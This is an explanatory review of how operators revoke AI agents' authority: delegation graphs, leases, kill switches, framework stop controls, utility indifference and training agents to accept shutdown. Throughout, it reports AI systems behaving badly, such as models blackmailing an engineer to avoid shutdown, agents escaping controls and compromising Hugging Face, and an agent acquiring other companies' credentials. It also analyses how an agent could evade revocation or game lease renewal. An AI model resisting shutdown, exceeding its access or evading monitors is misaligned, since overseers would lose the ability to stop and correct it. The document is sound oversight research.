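Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have each authorised the same specialist agent, which has started a helper. If the scheduling agent withdraws its authorisation and the software revokes the authority of every agent below it, the specialist and its helper lose their authority even though the billing agent has not withdrawn its authorisation. If the scheduling agent had instead been the specialist's only source of authority, the helper should lose its authority too, but software that checks only its own company's records will miss a helper that belongs to another company.

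Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that avoids both errors. Let $G$ be the network of delegations and $\text{reach}(G)$ the agents that some trusted starting point can reach by following links. Removing link $e$ should revoke

$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G - e),$$

which is the set of agents that had authority before and have no remaining source of it now. An agent belongs to this set exactly when every path to it used the removed link.

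When several removals happen at once, software has to apply the rule to all of them together. If the scheduling agent and the billing agent both withdraw, and the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original network, it finds another valid path each time and revokes nobody's authority, even though the two withdrawals together leave the specialist with none.

Shared agents, which have more than one source of authority, seem common enough for this to matter. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a popular agent framework. Thirteen of the combinations included a shared agent, and in 8 an agent was shared across organisations. Revoking everything below the removed link would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases, and the rule preserved the agent in all of them. In artificial networks of 2,000 agents with many links,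 revoking everything below the link wrongly cut off up to about 80 agents on average, though Liu and colleagues built these networks as stress tests and don't present them as typical.

The rule works only when any one source of authority is enough. If two people must both approve, as with some payments, removing either approval should end the authority, so the formula would have to change. The rule also covers only which agents should lose authority, not how to notify the services that must enforce the loss or what to do about jobs those agents have already sent out.

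### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Sometimes an agent keeps a permission because nobody noticed that the reason for it had ended. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies this in coding agents, which often hold broad access for a whole task even when they need some of that access for only a few minutes. In one example, an agent must add a time limit to one file and carry the change over to a second. It needs access to the second file only until the tests pass.

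Santos-Grueiro built a monitor, Portico, that grants such access on request and withdraws it when a trusted event, such as a passed test, shows that the subtask is over. For comparison, a second monitor made the same grants at the same points but never withdrew them. After the subtask ended, Portico rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old permission and the second monitor allowed all 10, which follows almost directly from their design. The more useful finding is that withdrawing permissions did not reduce task success, which was the same with both monitors, although there were few tasks.

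The agent's behavior also depended on which options it could see. In another version, Santos-Grueiro let the agent propose any action and blocked forbidden ones when it tried them. No forbidden action went through, but the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. It may therefore help to remove a withdrawn permission from the agent's list of options as well as block attempts to use it.

Portico assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that someone has written down what the task requires. It also handled the agent's requests one at a time. If several ran at once, an action the monitor approved just before the withdrawal could still take effect, unless the monitor checked again right before it did.

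### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Operators mostly rely on the controls that a framework provides, such as "pause for approval" and "cancel". *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks. The main tests used no language model because they examined what the framework does with a given plan. Each test ran a tiny workflow with a tool that recorded when its effect happened, which showed whether the effect came before or after the stop.

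| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | Nothing happens until someone decides | In all five frameworks that have this control, an action running alongside the pause took effect during it |
| Resume | Finished work does not run again | The Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph ran it twice; the other three tested did not |
| Cancel | Nothing happens after the cancellation | In all six, some kind of tool could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled |
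| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | Late effects in three frameworks; in CrewAI, the timeout appeared only after the work had finished; two avoided the problem |

Whether a cancellation worked often depended on how the tool was written. In several Python frameworks, a tool running in the main loop stopped cleanly, while the same tool on a separate thread kept running until it finished. Someone pressing "cancel" usually can't tell which kind is running. OpenAI's framework partly addressed this problem by not allowing time limits on tools it could not interrupt.

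Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval step, and found that pausing for approval held back only the actions scheduled for later steps. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause took effect before anyone could decide whether to approve. None of the 331 unrelated actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

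This causes trouble only if a model requests a sensitive action in parallel with the step that needs approval. Khan tested four models, most of them well behind the current ones, on three tasks chosen because they tend to produce such plans. An action ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%): 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. The action ran every time a model produced such a plan. Because of how Khan chose the tasks, 18% is not a normal rate. On a benchmark by other researchers, models mostly made important changes one at a time. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it.

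Sturdier software solves only part of the problem. Temporal, an engine that records each step so that long jobs can survive a crash, did not run finished work twice, but a cancelled job still took effect unless it regularly checked in with the engine. Khan's remedy is a separate program, outside the framework, that must approve every action before it happens. It let nothing escape in the same 1,200 runs but, like Portico, it works only if every action goes through it.

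No agent refused to stop in any of these tests. The frameworks simply carried out actions that the agents had already requested.

### When the provider has already accepted the action

A service may carry out an action under a permission it has already finished revoking. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro shows this with Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. Santos-Grueiro paused a request to write a message after it had passed Kafka's permission check. The permission was then deleted, and every server in the test applied the deletion. When the request resumed, Kafka still wrote the message. Kafka met its guarantee, since it would have refused any new request, but the deletion did not prove that older requests could no longer succeed.

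In NATS, a similar system, an operator could check a queue and see no stored or pending messages while a program that had already received a message could still act on it.

Santos-Grueiro separates three things an operator might mean by saying that a permission has ended: nobody can start anything new under it, nothing already started can have an effect the operator would reject, or nothing is running at all. The Kafka deletion achieved only the first. Operators often need the second, which doesn't always require the third. For example, if an agent has requested a merge that can only apply to one particular version of the code, it may be fine to let the merge finish.

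Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that blocks new uses of the permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before it reports success. This closed the gap in a small test installation without holding up unrelated requests. The operator has to wait a little longer for the report, which is reasonable because the report then confirms that the earlier requests have finished.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

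An agent may use dozens of such services at once. Zhu and Wang ask how an operator could verify that the agent's authority has ended across all of them.

An agent's authority can still have effects after the agent has stopped. For example, suppose a remote worker program serves two operators, A and B. Under A's authority, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. A then cancels the task and receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Shutting down the worker would prevent the purchase but also destroy B's work. Leaving it running could let it finish A's job as though B had requested it.

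#### The cut and the barriers

The protocol gives each grant of authority a generation number. Suppose A's current grant is generation 7. To revoke it, A's software retires generation 7 with a single permanent entry in a central ledger. From then on, nobody can use generation 7 to issue a credential, delegate to a sub-agent or enlarge a permission. Zhu and Wang call this the root cut.

The cut prevents new carriers but does not stop old ones. To stop the old ones, every system that can still accept an action has to install a barrier, a rule that refuses any action under generation 7. The systems learn of the cut at different times, so some actions will arrive after the cut but before the receiving system has installed its barrier. Each system records its actions and the barrier in order in its own log, and refuses any action under generation 7 that comes after the barrier. It issues a receipt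 for each action under generation 7 that it accepted before the barrier, if the action was still outstanding at the cut or arrived after the cut. The systems don't need to agree on the time, because each one compares only entries in its own log.

#### Messages in transit

Two systems can each report truthfully that they have nothing outstanding while a message is on its way from one to the other. The protocol therefore gives every such message a unique identifier, and the cut freezes the list of messages already sent under generation 7. Let $S$ be the identifiers that the systems report as sent, $T$ the frozen list, and $E$ the identifiers with a recorded ending. The accounts balance only if

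$$S = T = E.$$

Each message ends in exactly one of three ways: a system on the operator's list accepts it, a barrier refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. Counting messages would not be enough to account for every one, because if one of two messages disappeared and the other arrived twice, the totals would still match.

#### Work that someone else also authorised

Each piece of work has a record of which authorities would be enough for it and which one it is using. If authority from either A or B would be enough, the work can continue after A's is revoked by switching to B's. The switch must happen in one step, under B's current authority, and the work must stay unchanged, with no wider effects. If the work needs authority from both A and B, it ends when A withdraws.

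Preserving B's work is partly a matter of fairness, since B hasn't withdrawn anything. It also makes revocation easier to use, because an officer who knows that stopping one agent will break three other teams' systems will hesitate, perhaps for longer than is safe. Without the explicit switch, A's old authority could continue under B's name.

#### Three verdicts

A verifier uses the systems' reports to reach one of three verdicts. The verdict is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that something under generation 7 is still live or that a message is unaccounted for, even when other evidence is missing. Otherwise, if a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate". The verdict is "quiescent" only when every report has arrived and the accounts balance. Waiting doesn't change a verdict, so a system that never answers leaves it indeterminate permanently.

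Even after a verdict of "quiescent", an action that a provider accepted before its barrier may still take effect, like the bank transfer in processing. The operator gets receipts for these actions and an assurance that there will be no others. The verdict also doesn't mean that anyone has undone anything.

#### Tests and conditions

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on a program that ran locally. The most informative cases differ only in what the operator did after the agent scheduled an action.

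| What the operator did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted |
| Made the cut but installed no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused |
| The same, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with another process still relying on old records | 1 | Refused |

Since the action was already scheduled each time, the barrier explains the different outcomes. In two other cases, where a system gave no information or had no barrier, the verdict was correctly indeterminate. All 17 cases came out as expected. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to test it.

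These results show that the program follows the protocol. They are weak evidence that the protocol would work with commercial services, because the tests did not contact any and the "actions" were only file entries. Many existing services would need new features before they could install a barrier or issue the receipts.

Zhu and Wang also prove that a verdict of "quiescent" is never wrong if nine conditions hold. The most demanding are that the operator's list includes every system and channel the retired authority can reach, that each system checks every action against its barrier, and that every piece of work carries an accurate record of its authority. Two further conditions are needed only to guarantee that this verdict will come. They are, roughly, that every system eventually answers and that every message is eventually resolved. If a network link stays down, the verdict may never come.

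Another of their results shows that a better verifier could not remove this limit. Suppose a remote system provides neither a list of its outstanding work nor a barrier. The operator receives the same evidence whether the system is idle or about to carry out an old order, so any verifier that can confirm the system is idle will sometimes do so when an old order is about to run.

### The air base again

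In the invented air base example, suppose the agent does three things before the officer revokes its authority. It asks a regional network provider to apply a block, and the provider queues such changes and applies them once an hour. It starts a sub-agent on another machine to isolate computers in the maintenance hangar. It also uses its first credential to obtain a second, a key to the console that controls the base's network switches. Separately, the base hospital's administrator has authorised the same sub-agent to isolate hospital computers.

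| Measure | The queued block | The sub-agent | The second credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's task and receive an acknowledgement | Still due | May carry on | Still works |
| End the agent's process | Still due | Carries on | Still works for anyone who has a copy |
| Revoke the first credential | Still due, unless the provider checks permission again | Carries on with its own credential | Still works, unless the console also cancels keys derived from the first |
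| Remove the officer's delegation to the agent | Still due, unless the provider checks permission again | Loses the hangar, keeps the hospital | Stops working only if the console knows where the key came from |
| Make a cut, with barriers at the provider, the console and the switches | Refused, unless the provider accepted it before the barrier | Hangar jobs refused, hospital jobs continue | Refused |

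The officer could take the first three measures, receive a success message for each, and find an hour later that the provider had blocked an address the base needs. The sub-agent would still be isolating computers in the hangar.

It helps if the officer revokes authority before listing everything the agent has set up. Otherwise, the agent and its sub-agent may add more while the officer is making the list.

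The last row of the table assumes that the officer knows about the console. If the console is on the officer's list but doesn't answer, the verdict is indeterminate, so the officer knows to keep looking. But if the agent obtained the key unnoticed and the console isn't on the list, nobody asks the console for a report, and the verifier could return "quiescent" while the key still works. Zhu and Wang's proof doesn't cover this case because the proof assumes the list is complete.

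### What a planning agent adds

Almost all the problems described so far could happen without AI. Kafka and NATS are ordinary software, and Khan's main tests involved no language model. A payroll program can also leave behind a scheduled transfer, a copied key and a half-finished job. Engineers were working on these problems long before language models existed, and many of the remedies for agents, including ways of handling messages in transit, come from that work.

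The two kinds of system differ in how an operator can draw up the list. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that programmers of a conventional distributed system fix in code which parts call which others, whereas an agent works this out as it runs. An engineer can read the payroll program and list nearly everything it could ever contact. Nobody can do that for an agent that looks for another route when the first one fails. This is a difference of degree, because ordinary programs also load plug-ins and follow settings that their users change. But Mythos 5 picked up new accounts and other companies' credentials as it ran, which a payroll program doesn't do.

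Over a long run, an agent may also abandon several plans and leave a reservation or a sub-agent behind each time. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can continue after the agent that started it has moved on to something else. Asking the agent for a list is worthwhile, but even an honest agent's list may be incomplete, because the summary it works from may omit a sub-agent from a plan it dropped the day before.

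One solution is to let the agent's machine reach other systems only through a few gateways, each of which can install a barrier. The operator then doesn't need to predict which paths the agent will try. Khan's gate meets its own condition for network traffic this way, because the operating system blocks any connection that doesn't go through the gate.

A barrier at the gateway gives less protection the more outside access the agent needs to do its job. An agent that can reach only the firewall and the switches has few ways to create an unlisted carrier of its authority, while one with access to the open web has many, because a single permitted website may let it create accounts, schedule jobs or leave instructions for other programs. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, a gateway barrier would have cut off the agent that posted instructions for reusing its accounts, but the instructions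 would have stayed online.

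## Revocation designed for agents that can respond to it

Operators can make an agent's resistance to revocation useless by withdrawing its permissions in the systems it acts on, or by granting authority for short periods so that it expires unless renewed. Developers can make resistance less likely by giving the agent preferences under which it loses nothing when its authority is revoked, or by training it to accept correction.

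### Withdrawing permission at the systems the agent acts on

When the air base's firewall stops accepting the agent's commands, the officer doesn't need the agent to agree. The officer relies instead on the firewall, a fixed automatic system that doesn't look for ways around the change.

Companies now sell this as a kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". That is plausible for credentials that MuleSoft's software controls, but less so for a key that the agent obtained elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did.

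NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, acts on the agent's surroundings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave. The quarantine runs from separate hardware, so taking over its own machine would not give an agent control of the quarantine.

Okta, which sells login and access software, describes its "kill switch" for AI agents as a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server, which issues the tokens. After all three steps the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. Nothing is triggered automatically when an agent behaves oddly or breaks a policy. Okta plans to add automatic triggers,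 and until then it advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep a written procedure for staff.

These delays add up. Suppose an alert goes off at noon, staff take half an hour to decide, and tokens last an hour. If the administrator completes the three steps at 12:30 but forgets to revoke the existing tokens, a token issued at 12:29 works until 13:29.

OpenAI has shortened the time people take to stop an agent by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. It overhauled its procedure after its agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor now reads each agent's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI told Axios that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the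 breach.

The monitor depends on agents writing down what they are thinking, and they may do this less reliably in future. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors also already miss many attacks. In tests for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. Its monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

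Enforcement at the receiving systems works whether an agent resists revocation because of incentives or learned tendencies, since the firewall blocks its commands either way. But the cause determines how reliable the enforcement has to be. The earlier calculation considered an agent that knew revocation was coming and would lose the whole mission if it tried to evade revocation and failed. That agent gained by trying only if its chance of success was above one third, so enforcement that stops three attempts in four would remove its incentive. The same enforcement would be far too weak against a habit of persistence, because an agent that keeps trying gets a new chance each time.

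The main objection is that operators can withdraw permission only at systems they know about and can influence. One reply is to route everything through a few gateways. Another, from Blycha and colleagues, is an independent legal register that ties every agent to a responsible person. They want organisations to admit only registered agents. If enough organisations did, cancelling one registration could shut an agent out of many systems at once, including some its operator had never heard of. But they list participants outside the framework among its limits, and an agent looking for another route would probably find those participants' systems the easiest to use.

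### Leases that lapse without renewal

An ordinary grant of authority lasts until a revocation order arrives, so it stays in force if the link breaks. A lease would lapse in that case because it could not be renewed.

Suppose the officer at the air base replaces the 72-hour grant with a 15-minute lease. The officer's console sends a renewal to the firewall and the network switches every five minutes, and each renewal restarts the 15 minutes. The firewall and switches check the expiry time themselves, so the agent can't ignore it. If the link from the console fails, the agent's authority ends 10 to 15 minutes later, depending on when the last renewal arrived. Under the original grant, the agent could have kept its authority for almost 72 hours after the link failed.

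The 15-minute limit applies only to new commands. The regional network provider in the example applies queued changes once an hour, so a block that the agent requests in the last minute of its lease could take effect about 75 minutes after the link failed. In general, if a lease lasts $L$ and an accepted request can wait for up to $q$, the last effect can come as late as

$$L + q$$

after the last renewal. The provider can remove the second term by checking the lease again when it applies the change.

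Delegation can also extend a lease. If the agent can give a sub-agent a fresh 15-minute lease just before its own runs out, and the sub-agent can do the same for a helper, the authority can last up to 45 minutes. If the helper can then pass a lease back to the agent, the authority can last indefinitely. A rule that no lease can outlast the one it came from prevents this.

#### What a missed renewal costs

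Suppose one message in twenty, at random, fails to arrive. If the console sent only one renewal for each 15-minute lease, the agent would accidentally lose its authority about 14 times in 72 hours. With a renewal every five minutes, the agent would lose its authority only if three in a row failed, and the chance of that happening at least once in 72 hours is about 10%.

Real links often fail for longer, though, and an attacker who can jam the link until the lease runs out can disarm the agent. If the intrusion doubles every five minutes, two infected machines become sixteen during a 15-minute lapse.

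This is the main objection to leases in military use. Poor communications are one of the best reasons for granting standing authority, and a lease withdraws it when communications fail. Changing the lease's length doesn't solve the problem, because the firewall can't distinguish a cut link from an officer who has decided not to renew. A lease long enough for a good agent to work through an outage also lets a bad agent continue for that long after the officer stops renewing.

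The officer can give different powers leases of different lengths. Blocking traffic is easy to reverse, so that permission could last 12 hours, while the power to isolate machines could lapse after 15 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that irreversible tasks need stricter limits. The officer can also keep the renewing console on the base, so that losing contact with higher headquarters doesn't interrupt renewals. Armed forces face the same choice when they decide what a drone should do after losing its link.

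#### The incentive to secure renewal

Under an ordinary grant, an agent could gain by blocking the officer's revocation message. Under a lease, blocking messages would also block renewal, so the agent gains by making sure that the officer renews. If there is a 20% chance that the officer will stop renewing at some point, guaranteeing renewal would raise the agent's chance of success by up to 0.12, as much as guaranteeing protection from revocation would under an ordinary grant.

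The agent could seek renewal by doing good work, but it could also exaggerate the threat, leave out its mistakes, or time a large job to be half finished whenever a renewal is due. The officer can make these tactics less effective by basing the decision on evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the firewall's log, and by keeping the renewal key out of the agent's reach.

A person can't realistically make all these decisions. A 72-hour mission contains 288 periods of 15 minutes, and an officer with ten agents would have to make 40 decisions an hour, day and night. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management for the number of agents that one person can reliably oversee. If software renews the leases automatically, they still protect against a lost link, but no one has to check whether the agent is behaving well.

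Leases work whether an agent has an incentive to resist revocation or has learned to resist it, because expired credentials fail whatever the agent does. But the firewall should notify the agent that its authority has ended, since a persistent agent may treat an unexplained failure as a fault to work around.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something similar for AI chips. A chip would need a valid "operating license" to work, so an agent could lose its computing power as well as its permissions. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attackers. It also suggests that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all the most advanced chips.

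### Preferences under which revocation is no loss

An agent that loses nothing when its authority is revoked has no reason to resist. In the off-switch game, the agent loses nothing because it is uncertain about what people want. Other proposals change the agent's preferences directly.

#### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wanted to avoid this would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only slightly harder for a very intelligent system. He proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion instead.

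The usual method is compensation. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility and $U_S$ its utility after revocation. If the officer revokes its authority, the agent receives

$$U_S + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no revocation}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{revocation}].$$

The air base agent has a 0.9 chance of success with its authority and 0.3 without it, so the compensation is 0.6. The agent then expects 0.9 whether or not the officer revokes its authority, so it gains nothing by interfering with the decision.

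The compensation has to match the agent's own estimate of what the authority is worth. If the designers set it at 0.5 because that is their estimate, but the agent's is 0.6, the agent still has a reason to resist revocation. If they set it at 0.7, the agent has a reason to get its authority revoked, perhaps by misbehaving.

Even the correct amount of compensation can give the agent an incentive to influence when its authority is revoked. Suppose half of all days are quiet, and the agent with its authority always succeeds on them. The other half have a serious attack, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. The average is 0.9. Now suppose the agent can get the officer to revoke its authority on exactly the attack days, say by sending an alarming report. Every day without revocation is then quiet, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no revocation}]$ rises to 1, and the compensation brings the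 attack days up to 1 as well. The agent has raised its average by 0.1 without defending anything. Researchers call this managing the news. The designers can prevent it by basing the compensation on the agent's probability of success on the same day without revocation, which is 0.8 on an attack day.

A harder problem is that the agent has no incentive to keep the switch working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a solution. The AI must not want to prevent the switch from being pressed, must not want to cause it to be pressed, and must want to preserve the switch and what it does, even when the AI can modify itself. Compensation meets the first two. But if the cable from the officer's console comes loose, the agent expects 0.9 whether or not it reports the fault, so it has no reason to spend even a second reporting it. If unplugging the console freed some computing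 power for network defence, the agent would have a reason to unplug it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that accepts correction to repair broken safety measures, among other things.

For the same reason, the agent won't prepare to lose its authority. Suppose that keeping good notes would raise the base's chance after revocation from 0.3 to 0.4. The compensation would then fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the agent would still expect 0.9. It also gains nothing by making sure its sub-agents will receive the officer's order.

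Having people maintain the switch themselves, as they do on factory machines, deals well enough with the loose cable. It works less well for sub-agents and derived credentials, because the agent creates them as it runs and people may not know they exist.

A related proposal gives the agent the final goal of being shut down and makes useful work the way to achieve it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that this would act as a tripwire, because an AI that escaped human control would shut itself down rather than harm anyone. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this risk is less serious than it sounds. The risk does seem serious if the operator revokes authority only after misbehaviour, because that would reward the agent for misbehaving.

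#### Incomplete preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a good hour's work to a bad hour's, but has no preference between working for an hour and working for a day.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent indifferent between two coins in a short run and four coins in a long one would choose the short run if someone added a third coin to it. Thornley's agent would still pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning it doesn't rank every pair of options as better, worse or equal. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that the theorems predicting interference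 with shutdown all assume complete preferences.

An agent can rarely choose how long it will run, but it may be able to change the odds. For example, the officer might be equally likely to shut down the air base agent after 24 or 72 hours, and the agent might be able to make the later time more likely with some effort. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of this kind never gives up anything to change these odds.

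| | Chance of running 72 hours | Score if shut down at 24 hours | Score if shut down at 72 hours | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision alone | 50% | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Try to delay shutdown | 90% | 9 | 29 | 27 | 38 |

An agent that maximises its expected score tries to delay revocation. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and compares the sums, so it doesn't try to influence the decision. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any given moment, and who would therefore still work but wouldn't buy a seat belt.

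#### Training the preference

Cullen and colleagues train these preferences with an unusual reward. The agent faces the same small task many times over, without remembering its earlier attempts. Its reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ on attempt $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer runs. The first factor penalises repetition. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it a third time, and about 1.11 times for switching to the short run. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths, so its best strategy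 is to choose at random.

They first trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids with a button that delayed shutdown. On grids these agents had never seen, they collected a larger share of the coins available for the run length they chose than ordinarily trained agents did, by 11% or 18% depending on the algorithm. The researchers suspect that the random choices kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

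A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. A separate test then gave the models an option that had not come up in training, to give up part of their score to make a later shutdown more likely.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
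|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The second row is the most important because it shows that the training carried over to a new kind of choice. More randomness alone would not explain the result, because it would have moved both models towards 50%, and Llama moved away from it. But a fully neutral agent would never pay. If Qwen chose at random according to its probabilities, it would pay about 30% of the time, and almost certainly at least once in ten independent opportunities. If it always took its most likely option, it would almost never pay.

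Checks showed that Llama had also become less likely to influence shutdown when this would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned something broader than the researchers intended. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. These results are encouraging for a first test, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than carrying out tasks.

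#### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run or a hundred in a long one, a neutral agent would choose each half the time and average about 50. Cullen and colleagues would still give it a perfect score for usefulness, because they measure usefulness relative to the length chosen. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you would be better off with the money whether or not you go to jail. That argument leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

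Thornley replies that a neutral agent can be useful in the ordinary sense when it doesn't choose how long it runs, because it treats the odds of shutdown as fixed and does its work. At the air base, the officer decides when the mission ends and would want an agent that doesn't try to extend it. The drawback is that neutrality applies to every cause of shutdown. If an intruder is about to disable the agent, the agent won't sacrifice anything just to survive. It would stop the intruder only if doing so also helped the base for each length of time the agent might run.

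Sub-agents are another difficulty. A reader asked about them in the comments under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, and the respondent conceded that neutrality alone guarantees nothing, since a neutral agent would start sub-agents if they helped at every trajectory length. The respondent also pointed out that copies of a neutral agent are neutral, that making capable copies without this property would probably require separate training, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide what it was doing. The argument about copies is good, but it doesn't cover helpers built on another company's model. An agent can hire one of these and get a sub-agent that isn't neutral without training anything.

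The largest gap for standing authority is partial revocation. An agent that loses one permission keeps running, so the trajectories with and without the permission can have the same length, and Thornley's agent can prefer the one in which it keeps the permission. Developers might be able to train neutrality about when each permission ends, but Cullen and colleagues trained and tested only neutrality about shutdown.

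All these proposals target incentives. Compensation wouldn't help against a habit of working around errors, because the habit doesn't depend on what the agent expects to gain. Training for neutrality is a partial exception, because it rewards a pattern of choice and so produces a learned tendency. Thornley hopes this tendency will survive even if training gives the agent the wrong goals. It may be easier to instil than good goals in general, because the length of a run is easy to observe and the rule is simple. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

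### Training the disposition to accept correction

The most direct approach is to train agents to give up authority when their operator asks. If this works, agents will tend to comply rather than resist. The training can also change their incentives, because an agent that values accepting correction has a reason not to resist.

#### *Teaching Claude Why*

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of doing this after Claude 4 models behaved badly in tests. In one fictional scenario, a model working for a company learns from emails that an engineer is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In two similar scenarios, models had a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The blackmail scenario is especially relevant here because it tests what a model does before anyone orders it to stop, which most shutdown experiments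 leave out.

Averaged over the three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
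| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples had surprisingly little effect, even though every one showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Adding reasons helped much more. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet they worked as well as the largest set with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Their quality mattered a great deal. A Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and misbehaviour was 19% without that step.

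In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The researchers think this was too narrow, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

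After the training on advice, a model in the blackmail scenario considered several ways to avoid being shut down and rejected them. It reasoned that the company's leaders had approved the decision and that its own disagreement didn't entitle it to use unethical means. An operator would want this result, but it depended partly on the model judging the decision legitimate, which the emails made easy. An officer who revokes authority in a hurry may not supply such evidence.

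Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", a term from management theory for the range of orders that someone carries out without question. They want agents to question more orders, because harmful requests can otherwise pass down a long chain unchallenged. Agents should probably still obey a verified revocation order without question, since wrongly giving up a permission is usually less harmful than wrongly keeping it. Wrongly giving one up could still do harm at the air base, which is one more reason to give the agent a reliable way to check who sent the order.

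#### Does the training generalise?

The main objection is that an agent may learn to accept correction only in situations like those in its training. Kutasov and colleagues found this when they first trained a model on scenarios that resembled the test. Misbehaviour fell in the test but not in separate, broader audits, so the test became less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

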